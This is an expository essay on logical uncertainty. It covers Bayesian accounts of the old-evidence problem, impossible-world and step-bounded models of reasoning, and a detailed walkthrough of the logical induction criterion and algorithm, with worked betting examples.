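Logical discoveries can also change opinions about the physical world. The best-known case is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newtonian mechanics predicts. Astronomers had long known about the discrepancy, and some had proposed an undiscovered planet to explain it. In the 1910s Einstein realised his general theory of relativity accounted for the shift. According to *The Problem of Old Evidence*, an article on the website Bayesian Spectacles, most physicists think this gave the theory substantial support, perhaps more than the 1919 solar eclipse observations did.

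The standard Bayesian rules seem unable to explain this support. Let T be general relativity and E the shift in Mercury's orbit. Evidence E supports T if P(T given E) is higher than P(T). But Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1 and

P(T given E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T).

The philosopher Clark Glymour presented this difficulty in 1980, and it became known as the *problem of old evidence*. The consequence, as Eells puts it, is that evidence people already know apparently cannot support a newly invented theory.

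What Einstein learned in the 1910s was that T entails E, and a coherent reasoner cannot learn this because she was certain of it all along. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), makes room for the discovery by adding "T entails E" to the language as a sentence with no internal structure. The probability rules treat it like p or q, so it can have any probability. To give it some of the meaning of entailment, he imposes a constraint:

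P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

In other words, whenever A and "A entails B" are both true, B is true as well.

Suppose Einstein begins with P(T) = 0.2. He thinks a true theory of gravity would probably account for Mercury's orbit, so he gives "T entails E" a probability of 0.6 if T is true and 0.2 if T is false. He is certain of E throughout.

| T | "T entails E" | Before the discovery | After it |
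|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43 |
| true | false | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.28 = 0.57 |
| false | false | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0 |

The discovery raises P(T) from 0.2 to about 0.43, although Einstein has observed nothing new.

The extra sentence is essential here because deleting the row on which T is true and E is false would not represent the discovery. As Pettigrew points out, Einstein is certain of E, so that row already has probability 0 and deleting it changes nothing.

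All of the support comes from the assumption that 0.6 is higher than 0.2. If we swap the two numbers, the same discovery lowers P(T) to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08. Under Garber's method, then, a logical discovery can support a theory, but the constraint does not guarantee that it will. The method also explains support only at the moment of discovery. A physicist today may have been certain of both E and the entailment since her student days, yet still count Mercury's orbit as evidence for relativity. A Bayesian needs a different account of support to explain that.

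The constraint is more informative when B is uncertain, as in the case of pi. Let A be the conjunction of a few axioms of PA that are enough to calculate the digit, and let D again be the sentence that the digit is a 7. A reasoner who is certain of A gives "A entails D" a probability of 0.1 and "A entails not-D" a probability of 0.9. By the constraint, D is true whenever "A entails D" is, so P(D) is at least 0.1. Likewise, P(not-D) is at least 0.9. The two must add up to 1, so P(D) is exactly 0.1, the sensible answer that ordinary coherence rules out.

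But the constraint captures only part of what "entails" means. The ordinary conditional "if A then B" also satisfies it, and a reasoner who meets the constraint can be certain that A entails B and that B entails C while being certain that A does not entail C.

Eells raised a more serious objection. Garber's reasoner uses a small language suited to the problem she is working on, but she can still combine its sentences with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" as often as she likes. The probability rules require her to be certain of every tautology that results, however long it is. She is still omniscient about propositional logic, where certainty about all tautologies is already beyond any known practical method. One of Pettigrew's examples shows that even short tautologies cause trouble. A first-year student has just learned about truth tables, and her teacher asks her about Peirce's law:

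((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if ... then".

The sentence is true on all four rows of its truth table, but a reasoner is surely not irrational if she starts out uncertain and grows more confident as she fills in each row. Garber's rules require her to be certain from the outset.

Skipper and Bjerring add that a restricted language is the wrong explanation for human ignorance. They say people overlook consequences because they have limited time and attention, even when they understand every word. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (2021) argues that solutions like Garber's already assume that a person's mind consists of separate bodies of belief, and that this assumption solves the problem by itself. The argument is understandable, since a reasoner with a separate language for each problem has something close to a separate set of opinions for each.

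### Worlds that contain contradictions

Hintikka's impossible worlds are a more general way to represent logical ignorance. Skipper and Bjerring extend his idea from belief to probability. A person spreads her probability over the worlds, possible and impossible, that she has not ruled out. Her probability for A is the sum of the probabilities she gives to the worlds where A is true.

The approach must specify how far these worlds may depart from logic. Without restrictions, the theory can represent any pattern of opinion, even that of someone who cannot reason, which is the same drawback Halpern and Pucella found in models of knowledge.

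If the worlds must obey some weaker logic, the person becomes omniscient about that logic. In intuitionistic logic, for example, "A or not-A" is not a general law, but there are still infinitely many theorems, and many of them are too complicated for anyone to recognise.

Skipper and Bjerring show that a world cannot respect every trivial inference, such as a single use of modus ponens, and still fail in long arguments, which rules out the compromise of allowing only long arguments to fail. Suppose that D is a theorem of PA, and take a world at which all of PA's axioms are true and D is not. In a proof of D, the first line that is not true at this world cannot be an axiom, so it follows by one simple rule from earlier lines, all of which are true there. The world therefore violates a trivial inference, so D is true at any world that respects every trivial inference and at which the axioms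 are true.

The result does not depend on exactly which inferences count as trivial, as long as every longer proof breaks down into trivial steps. Nor does it depend on worlds. If a person's probability may never fall across a trivial step, and such steps lead from A to S₁, from S₁ to S₂ and eventually to B, then

P(A) ≤ P(S₁) ≤ P(S₂) ≤ ... ≤ P(B).

Although each inequality looks like a minimal demand on a competent person, together they restore the full requirement that if A entails B, she must give B at least as high a probability as A, however hard the entailment is to see.

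### Paying for thought

Pettigrew accepts worlds without restrictions and bases the standard of competence on when a person ought to think. His worlds are those that are personally possible in roughly Hacking's sense, so he has to explain what is wrong with someone who never bothers to rule any out. He answers that thinking has benefits and drawbacks like any other activity, and that a person is irrational if she fails to do it when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

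He relies on a theorem that Good published in 1967. Suppose a person can get some information for free before she makes a decision. By her own current probabilities, she should expect to decide at least as well with the information as without it, and better if it might change her decision. The same holds for information she gets by reasoning, except that she has to subtract the time and effort the reasoning takes from the expected benefit.

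This deals with Savage's bettor. Suppose the prize for naming a remote digit of pi is $10. If she gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1, a guess is worth $1 to her. Calculating the digit would win her $10, so she should do it if the effort costs her less than $9. If the prize were 10 cents, calculating would gain her only 9 cents over guessing, so she should guess.

What the theory requires also depends on the person. Someone who has taught logic for years has no excuse for doubting "if not (A or B), then not A", because she could check it with almost no effort. A beginner may have to work hard to verify an equally simple law. The theory requires logical omniscience of an agent who can acquire all logical knowledge instantly and without effort, because an accuracy version of Good's theorem shows that such knowledge is worth having even when no bet depends on it. This agent need not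 know every empirical fact, since making observations may still take effort. To know all the truths of arithmetic, she would have to be more powerful than any computer.

But the expected benefit depends on the person's own probabilities, and these can be almost anything. If, for no good reason, she gives probability 0.999 to the digit being a 3, she values a guess at $9.99, and the calculation seems to be worth only one more cent. The theory lets her skip it unless it takes almost no effort, although she is the person who most needs it. She may also find it hard to work out whether a piece of reasoning is worth the effort, because that too takes reasoning.

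A further objection is that Pettigrew has replaced logical omniscience with personal omniscience. His rules require a person to be certain of any sentence that is true at all her personally possible worlds, but she might not have noticed that it is true at all of them. He answers that she excludes worlds only through her own cognitive activity, so she cannot fail to realise that she has excluded every world at which a sentence is false.

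This answer avoids the objection because the worlds it allows need not obey the rules of logic. Suppose a reasoner proved A on Monday and "if A then B" on Tuesday, but has never put them together. A world where both are true and B is false remains open to her, so she need not be certain of B. But because the theory allows such worlds, it can't require her to use modus ponens, and can only show that doing so would be worth the effort.

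### Counting the steps

Skipper and Bjerring also leave their impossible worlds unrestricted, but they measure competence by the number of inference steps a person can take. They fix a set of inference rules and a number n, and say that A *n-entails* B if someone can get from A to B with at most n applications of the rules. Unlike ordinary entailment, this relation is not transitive. Suppose n is 1 and the only rule lets someone infer either half of a conjunction. Then "(A and B) and (A and B)" 1-entails "A and B", and "A and B" 1-entails A. But "(A and B) and (A and B)" does not 1-entail A, because getting there takes two steps.

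An impossible world in their model is simply a list of sentences. When a person reasons, she may add to each list sentences that follow from it within n steps, and the world keeps its probability. (Possible worlds already include all their consequences, so they stay as they are.) Suppose that she has three impossible worlds:

- The first has probability 0.5 and contains A and "if A then B".
- The second has probability 0.2 and contains B.
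- The third has probability 0.3 and contains only not-A.

At first P(B) is 0.2. One use of modus ponens adds B to the first world, and P(B) rises to 0.7.

The usual rules have provable step-bounded versions. If A n-entails B and P(A) = x, then some n-step reasoning will bring P(B) to at least x. If a tautology has a proof of at most n steps, a reasoner can become certain of it. If A n-entails B, the reasoner can come to assign B probability 1 conditional on A.

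The definition of conditional probability has to change, because a world can contain both A and B without containing the sentence "A and B". The new definition of P(A given B) is the total probability of the worlds that contain both A and B, divided by the total probability of the worlds that contain B. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition.

The model escapes the dilemma. The person in the example is competent because she can reach B in one step, but she is not omniscient because she cannot reach everything. She could finish a very long proof through many short efforts, each starting where the last one stopped, but this is no objection to the model because she would have done all the work.

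The model has two limitations, however. The number n limits the length of each inference but not how many inferences a person makes. Everything that follows from a world within n steps can go onto its list at once, so even a one-step reasoner may add "A or C" for every sentence C. The model also leaves out the effort of searching for a proof. If ten moves are available at every stage, there are 10^20 possible sequences of twenty moves. Someone who could easily follow any one of them may never find the one that proves her theorem.

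The other problem is that reasoning can raise the probability of an ordinary sentence but never lower it, because sentences are only ever added to worlds. Suppose D, which says that the digit of pi is a 7, is false, and a person who is certain of the axioms gives it a probability of 0.1. With enough steps she can refute D and become certain of not-D. A real person would then abandon D, but here the worlds that contained D still contain it, so P(D) stays at 0.1 and the probabilities of D and not-D add up to 1.1.

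Pettigrew's rule suggests a remedy, which is to delete a world once the reasoner finds a contradiction in it. P(D) would then fall to 0. Pettigrew regards his project as complementary to Skipper and Bjerring's, since they describe how someone makes a logical discovery and he describes how she should respond to it. A combined theory would still need new proofs of the step-bounded rules, because deleting worlds changes the probabilities of the remaining worlds.

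The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model covers what a person can infer but not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring concede that it contains no positive duties but deny that it needs any. Someone who drew every inference she could would fill her mind with trivialities, and they think a formal theory does not have to specify which inferences she should draw, just as it does not have to specify which evidence she should gather. That is reasonable for useless consequences such as "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", but less convincing for the person who gives rain a probability of 0.9 and "rain or snow" 0.2 and is about to decide whether to take a coat. Under Pettigrew's comparison of costs and benefits, she should reconsider.

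Neither theory explains why one in ten is the right probability for an unknown digit of pi. A person who has noticed that exactly one of the ten possible values is correct must make the ten probabilities add up to 1, but she could still give 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the whole tradition of relaxing coherence until someone finds a proof leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime. Their own proposal returns to Hacking's idea of a weaker bookmaker but limits the bookmaker's computing power, so the reasoner has to withstand only betting strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time.

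## Logical induction: the criterion and the algorithm

In *Logical Induction*, as in the classical Dutch book, a reasoner's probabilities are prices. If she gives D a probability of 0.1, she must buy or sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if D is true. But Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bettors to programs with limited running time, and they count a program as beating her only if its winnings can grow without limit while its losses cannot. Their criterion allows her to lose money because she has not worked something out yet, provided that no program beats her in this sense.

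### Prices, theorems and worlds

Each day the reasoner posts a list that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, and a single program must be able to compute all the lists. In the algorithm described below, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any day, so she could record the whole list by writing down only those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, in which she fills in one column a day.

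Writing the prices down separates what she believes from what she could work out. Most people know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with thirty-one ones they would have to stop and count. Until they did, the answer would not be among their beliefs, and the spreadsheet records only beliefs.

Theorems come from a *deductive process*, a program that releases a finite set of sentences on the first day, adds to it on later days, and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the sentences available by day n are the theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters. The reasoner can read all of the released sentences, and tries to anticipate the process by giving high prices to sentences the process will release later and low prices to those it will refute.

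Many bets stay open for a long time, so the theory uses worlds to value shares in sentences that the process has not decided. A world makes every sentence true or false, like a row in an infinite truth table. It is *propositionally consistent* if it treats "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" correctly, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true. A sentence that begins with "every" or "some" counts as a single unit, whatever it contains. The *plausible* worlds on day n are the propositionally consistent ones in which every sentence the process has released by day n is true.

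A plausible world can be badly wrong about arithmetic. For example, it can make Goldbach's conjecture true and "28 is the sum of two primes" false until the process releases the second sentence or the conditional linking the two. Each release deletes rows from the table, as a new proof does in Hacking's and Pettigrew's theories.

Every tautology, however long, is true in all the worlds from the first day. Eells objected to Garber's theory because it requires a reasoner to respect every tautology in this way. But in logical induction the worlds determine only what a bettor's shares could be worth, not the reasoner's prices. She may price Peirce's law at 30 cents on day 5, as long as she does not keep it there indefinitely.

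The deductive process eventually releases "if 3 has F, then some x has F", along with the same conditional for every other number, and the prices must become consistent with each of them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) therefore overstates the problem when it objects that the method ignores the structure of "every" and "some", and so does not relate "some x has F" to its instances. The process never supplies a link between a general statement and all its instances taken together. This link is Gaifman's condition, and no coherent probabilities for PA can satisfy it if a program can approach them.

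### Traders

A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day, which is a formula that turns prices into orders. A positive order buys shares at the posted price, and a negative order sells them. When a trader sells, it receives the price now and owes $1 per share if the sentence is true. Orders can include fractions of a share.

The formula can use the price of any sentence on any day up to the present one. It can combine prices and fixed fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing, with division by zero ruled out. For example, an order for A on day 7 might be the amount by which A's price on day 6 exceeds B's price on day 7, or zero if it doesn't. If the two prices are 0.5 and 0.2, the trader buys 0.3 shares of A. Every such formula is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly.

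The trader must write down its formula for day n in polynomial time, which means that some fixed polynomial, such as n³ + 50, limits the number of steps it takes on day n. The trader can take more steps each day, but not enough to go through all 2^n rows of a growing truth table. The program that sets the prices has no such time limit.

Some traders make money without using any information about what a sentence means or whether it is true. One of them compares the prices of A and "not not-A", buys shares of the cheaper sentence, and sells the same number of shares of the other. The number of shares equals the price difference in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not-A" costs 60, the trader buys 0.2 shares of A for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not-A" for 12. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the shares cancel out and the trader keeps 4 cents.

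If the reasoner leaves this gap open, the trader earns 4 cents every day at no risk. If she instead narrows it gradually, to 1/n of a dollar on day n, the trader earns 1/n² dollars that day, and his total profit stays below $1.65. But the reasoner also has to withstand another trader, who could order n times as many shares on day n and earn 1/n dollars, for a total profit that grows without limit.

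### Exploitation

A trader's *net worth* in a world is the cash it has received, minus the cash it has paid, plus the value of its shares if that world is the true one. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that knows basic arithmetic and has some doubts about the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture.

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares |
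| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share |

The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the orders cost $2.47. Before the process has released anything relevant, the trader's net worth could be as low as −$6.47, if 1+1=2 is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true, or as high as $1.53, if 1+1=2 is true and the conjecture is false. Once the process releases "1+1=2", the only plausible values are $0.53 if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false, so the trader has made a profit either way.

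A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the process releases the sentence on day 10.

| Day | Total spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
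| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its gains are unbounded, so it exploits the market. If the reasoner had raised the price to $1 on day 30, the trader's profit would have stopped at $14.50, so the trader would not have exploited her.

The lower limit allows prices to reflect reasonable uncertainty. Let Con again be the sentence that no number codes a proof of 0=1 from PA, and suppose PA is consistent, so that it neither proves nor refutes Con. A trader who buys a share of Con for 50 cents every day could be $50 ahead or $50 behind after 100 days, and no release will ever settle which. The possible gain and the possible loss both grow without bound, so this trader cannot exploit a permanent price of 50 cents.

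Traders can nevertheless exploit bad prices on sentences that the process never decides. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

| A | B | Shares pay | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $20 | $15 |
| true | false | $10 | $5 |
| false | true | $10 | $5 |
| false | false | $0 | −$5 |

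When the process releases "A or B", the last row disappears and the portfolio is worth at least $5 more than it cost. If the prices don't change and the trader keeps buying, the trader exploits the market, although neither A nor B ever pays out.

A simpler rule would pay traders only when the process releases the sentence they hold. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that prices would then predict whether a sentence will be proved, not whether it is true. Con and its negation should then both have a price of 0, since PA proves neither. Under the rule that uses worlds, one share of each is always worth $1 in total, so the sum of their prices must approach 1.

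The upper limit also concerns what shares could be worth, so a trader can exploit the market even if its shares never pay out. If PA does not refute A and A's price falls towards 0, a trader can buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, a third when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, while the number of shares it holds grows without limit. On every day there is a plausible world in which A is true and each share pays $1, so the trader's plausible net worth has no upper limit.

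### The criterion

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* for a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a *logical inductor*.

The bookmaker who has looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi corresponds to a polynomial-time trader with the digit written into its program. This trader profits from the first day that D costs 10 cents, but it stops profiting when the reasoner computes the digit and corrects her price, so her earlier ignorance doesn't violate the criterion. She would violate it if she never corrected the price, or if she made the same mistake about one sentence after another in a pattern that a fast program could detect and bet on safely.

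The logical induction criterion covers every polynomial-time program, including those nobody has thought of writing, whereas Hacking's limit on the bookmaker's knowledge depends on what people have noticed.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for convenience. They note that the same construction works if traders have to run in linear time, where the number of steps grows only in proportion to n. The resulting prices would reflect fewer patterns, but a program could compute them faster.

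*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes a possible use for such prices in game theory. Two programs can read each other's source code, and each must decide whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate either has a proof or doesn't. With a logical inductor, it could put a price on "my opponent will cooperate" and adjust that price while it searches for a proof.

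### MarketMaker: prices at which a trader gains nothing

It is not obvious that any market can meet the criterion, because its prices must keep traders from exploiting it, and traders base their orders on those prices. The algorithm's first component, MarketMaker, handles a single trader. The trader submits a formula that gives its order at any price, so MarketMaker can work out the trader's response in advance.

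A trader who orders 0.7 − p shares of A at price p gains (0.7 − p)(v − p), where v is A's truth value (1 or 0).

| Price | Order | Gain if A is true | Gain if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | buy 0.3 | +$0.18 | −$0.12 |
| 0.7 | none | $0 | $0 |
| 0.9 | sell 0.2 | −$0.02 | +$0.18 |

At 70 cents the trader orders nothing, so it can gain nothing. To find such prices in general, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them:

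new price = old price + order, cut off at 0 and 1.

For this trader, the rule raises a price of 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and lowers a price of 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. It keeps a price of 0.7 at 0.7, and a price that the rule leaves unchanged is called a *fixed point*.

A strategy that involves k sentences needs k prices, which together are a point in a k-dimensional cube. The adjustment rule moves each point of the cube to another point of the cube, and it does so continuously because the orders are continuous. A theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that every such rule has at least one fixed point. At a fixed point there are three possibilities for each sentence:

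- The trader orders no shares and gains nothing.
- The trader buys. Adding a positive order leaves the price unchanged only if the price is already 1, so the trader pays $1 for a share that pays at most $1.
- The trader sells. The price must then be 0, so the trader receives nothing and may have to pay.

It follows that the day's orders gain nothing in any world. MarketMaker does not need to know which sentences are true.

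Applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to a fixed point, as the double-negation trader shows. If A costs 40 cents and "not not-A" costs 60, the trader orders +0.2 shares of A and −0.2 shares of "not not-A". The rule changes the prices to 60 and 40, and applying it again changes them back. Its fixed points are the pairs of equal prices, but it never reaches one from an unequal start because it only swaps the two prices.

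MarketMaker therefore searches through all finite lists of rational-number prices until it finds one at which the orders for day n gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world. It can test each list because the sentences in those orders have only finitely many combinations of truth values.

The small allowance is necessary because the exact fixed point may not be a fraction. For example, a trader who orders 0.5 − p² shares at price p orders none only when p is the square root of one half, about 0.7071. At a price of 0.707, the trader buys 0.000151 shares and could gain about $0.000044. That is within the allowance of about $0.000061 on day 14, but the allowance halves on day 15, and MarketMaker has to find a closer fraction. Because orders change continuously with price, fractions close enough to the fixed point always pass the test.

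The daily allowances start at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a dollar, and their sum stays below $1 however many days pass. The trader's total gain is therefore less than $1 in every world, so the trader cannot exploit the market.

### "My price is below 50 cents"

If traders could use formulas with jumps, any market could be exploited. Let L be the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Arithmetic can express L because a program computes the prices and Gödel's technique lets a sentence refer to itself. A trader who buys one share of L when it costs less than 50 cents, and sells one share otherwise, would profit at any price.

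If the price is 49 cents, L is true, so the trader buys a share and makes 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, L is false, so the trader sells a share and keeps the 50 cents. The trader makes at least 50 cents at any price. The adjustment rule has no fixed point, since it moves every price below 50 cents up to $1 and every other price down to $0. There is a sentence like L for each day, so the trader could exploit any market by waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next.

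A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. For example, it might buy one share at any price below 49 cents, sell one share at any price above 51 cents, and order 100 × (0.5 − p) shares in between, which is zero at 50 cents. A steeper formula would narrow that two-cent range, but the order would still have to be zero at some price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision. Traders can see the prices, but a small enough difference between two prices barely changes their orders.

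A logical inductor also gives sensible prices to such sentences. Let Lₙ be the sentence "the price of Lₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Lₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If the sentences mention 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents. It must then keep landing just above or just below 80 cents in a way that no polynomial-time trader can predict. If the price looked more than 80% likely to land below 80 cents, the sentence would look equally likely to be true, and traders would profit by buying it. Anyone who later computes the exact price can see which side it was on.

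The paper compares this to a situation in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you become confident that it is false, you have a reason to believe it. It is best to keep your probability so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

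Garrabrant and colleagues mention an alternative to forbidding jumps, which is to let traders submit a range of acceptable orders at a given price. At 50 cents, the trader who bets on L could then accept anything from selling one share to buying one, and the market could settle on an order of zero.

### Budgeter: limiting each trader's losses

MarketMaker can defeat one trader, but there are infinitely many. Adding up all their orders and running MarketMaker against the sum as if it were one trader is not enough on its own.

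Suppose one trader orders 0.7 − p shares of A at price p, another orders 0.4 − p, and the sum weights the first order by 1/2 and the second by 1/4. The combined order is 0.45 − 0.75p, which is zero at a price of 0.6. At that price the first trader's weighted order buys 0.05 shares and the second's sells 0.05. If A is true, the first trader gains 2 cents and the second loses 2 cents. If similar bets keep turning out the same way, the first trader's winnings grow without limit, but the second trader's losses cancel them, so the sum never gains anything.

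Budgeter, the second component, prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. On each day it first checks whether the trader's original strategy would already have lost the whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time. If so, it cancels all further orders. Otherwise it multiplies the day's orders by

1 / max(1, possible loss today / money left),

using whichever plausible world gives the smallest result. A trader who has $1 left and wants three shares at 50 cents could lose $1.50, so Budgeter multiplies its order by 2/3 and it buys two shares. If the trader can afford its orders in every plausible world, Budgeter leaves them alone.

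The right budget depends on the trader. The trader that bought "1+1=2" for 50 cents a day had to wait until day 10 for the process to release the sentence. With a budget of $1, it would stop after the second day and never see a profit. With $5, it could keep buying until the sentence was released, since it never risked more than $4.50. Any trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget never restricts its trades.

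Scaling the orders down also keeps them continuous. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh restate the algorithm with a simpler rule that cancels any order the trader can't afford. This brings back jumps, although they say it makes no difference. Suppose a trader with 50 cents left wants one share at any price, while another trader with plenty of money always sells a tenth of a share. Under the simpler rule, their combined order is +0.9 at prices up to 50 cents and −0.1 above that, so no price brings it to zero, and neither 0 nor 1 works as a fixed point. Under Budgeter's rule, the first trader's order shrinks gradually to half a share at $1. The combined order at that price is to buy 0.4 shares, which cannot make a profit.

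### TradingFirm: all the traders at once

The third component, TradingFirm, combines every polynomial-time trader into one. No program can decide in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm builds its list of traders from all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program in a pair for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it counts as placing no orders that day. The list therefore contains every polynomial-time trader at least once and nothing else.

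Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. TradingFirm makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget from 1 dollar up. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with a budget of b dollars by 2^−(k+b) and adds up the results. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but on a given day all the copies above a certain budget place the same orders, so TradingFirm can treat them as one.

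The weights limit the total possible loss to $2. The weighted possible losses of trader 1's copies are 1/4, 2/8, 3/16, 4/32 of a dollar and so on, which add up to $1. Trader 2's add up to 50 cents, trader 3's to 25 cents, and so on.

The whole algorithm repeats three steps every day:

1. TradingFirm reads all earlier prices and the theorems released so far, and produces one combined strategy.
2. MarketMaker finds prices at which that strategy gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world.
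3. The reasoner posts those prices.

These steps do not refer to numbers or arithmetic. If the sentences had arbitrary labels, the program would receive from the deductive process only facts such as that sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true and sentence 8517 is false. The prices come to reflect arithmetic only through traders that have found a profitable pattern.

### Why no trader can exploit these prices

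MarketMaker's allowances add up to less than 1, so the combined trader never gains as much as $1 in any world. Now take a single copy, say of trader k with a budget of b dollars, and let X be its net worth before weighting. The combined trader's net worth is 2^−(k+b) × X plus the weighted net worth of all the other copies. The other copies can't have lost more than $2 between them in any plausible world, so

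2^−(k+b) × X − 2 < 1, and therefore X < 3 × 2^(k+b).

This limit holds on every day and in every plausible world.

Suppose some polynomial-time trader exploited the market. It would be some trader k on TradingFirm's list. Its losses would be bounded, so for some budget b its copy would place the same orders from day k onwards. Leaving out the first k − 1 days changes net worth by only a finite amount, so the copy's net worth would also have no upper bound. This contradicts the fact that the copy's net worth is always less than 3 × 2^(k+b). So no polynomial-time trader exploits these prices, and the algorithm produces a logical inductor for any deductive process.

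This does not conflict with the proof that no coherent assignment for PA is computable. A program can compute each day's prices, but those prices may be incoherent every day. The criterion restricts only how the errors behave over the whole infinite sequence.

The limit on a trader's winnings can be enormous. With a budget of $1, the limit is $12 for the first trader on the list and about $7.6 × 10^30 for the hundredth. A trader's position depends on the order in which TradingFirm happens to list the programs, so even a very simple strategy could come late. The criterion is still satisfied, because it requires only that some limit exists.

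## What logical inductors learn, and what the guarantees leave out

The logical induction criterion refers only to traders and their winnings. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from it, nearly always by the same kind of argument. If the prices lacked a given property, some polynomial-time trader would exploit them, which the criterion rules out. The results therefore hold for every logical inductor, whatever algorithm sets its prices.

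One example illustrates most of them. Let g be a program that takes a whole number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer to run as n grows. Let Gₙ be the sentence "g(n) is 0, 1 or 2", and let G be the sentence "g(n) is 0, 1 or 2 for every n". PA proves each Gₙ, because the record of g's run on n is a proof, but suppose it cannot prove G.

### Where the prices end up

The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could exploit a price that swung forever. If the price of a sentence G kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low point and sell it at the next high point, earning at least 20 cents per swing. The trader must never hold more than one share. If it bought 10 shares on the first swing, 100 on the second, 1,000 on the third and so on, its possible losses would have no limit, and it would not count as exploiting the market.

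The limits also form a coherent assignment. If a theorem's price settled below $1, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share every day, as in the example of "1+1=2". A similar trader enforces the addition rule. Suppose it is a theorem that A and B are not both true, and the prices settle at 30 cents for A, 40 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". Each day the trader sells one share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents and buys one share of "A or B" for 60. The shares cancel out in every remaining world, so the trader keeps the 10 cents.

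Neither result is hard to achieve on its own. A program that assigns every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 afterwards, also gives every theorem a limit of 1. The limits of Demski's random theories are fully coherent. The more interesting guarantees of logical induction concern the probabilities it assigns before a proof is found.

### Believing theorems ahead of their proofs

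*Provability induction* is a result about any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. Writing down Gₙ takes almost no time, even if running g on n would take centuries, so for all large enough n, the reasoner prices Gₙ above 90 cents by day n. If the shortest proof of Gₙ has 2^n characters, the process will not release G₅₀ until about day 10^15.

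The trader behind this result waits for a day on which Gₙ costs less than 90 cents, buys one share and holds it until the process releases Gₙ. Then it looks for the next cheap sentence. It holds at most one unsettled share at a time, so it risks less than $1, and it gains at least 10 cents on each share. If the price dropped below 90 cents infinitely often, its winnings would grow without limit.

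Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many results without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones that he could not prove himself.

The rate of one sentence a day is arbitrary. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form a sequence that is also easy to write down, so the reasoner eventually learns at least two sentences a day. The same argument works for any polynomial rate. Once the reasoner has learned the pattern, its later prices for the same sentences also stay near $1.

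She also learns how sentences are related when she cannot tell which are true. Exactly one of "g(n) = 0", "g(n) = 1" and "g(n) = 2" is true, and the sum of their prices on day n approaches $1. If they cost 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe exactly $1. The general theorem covers any linear relation that a program can generate quickly. For example, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices will eventually add up to about $3.

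### One in ten for a digit of pi

Relaxed coherence cannot explain why each possible value of an unknown digit of pi should have a probability of one in ten. Logical inductors learn to assign this probability, provided that the digits are hard to predict.

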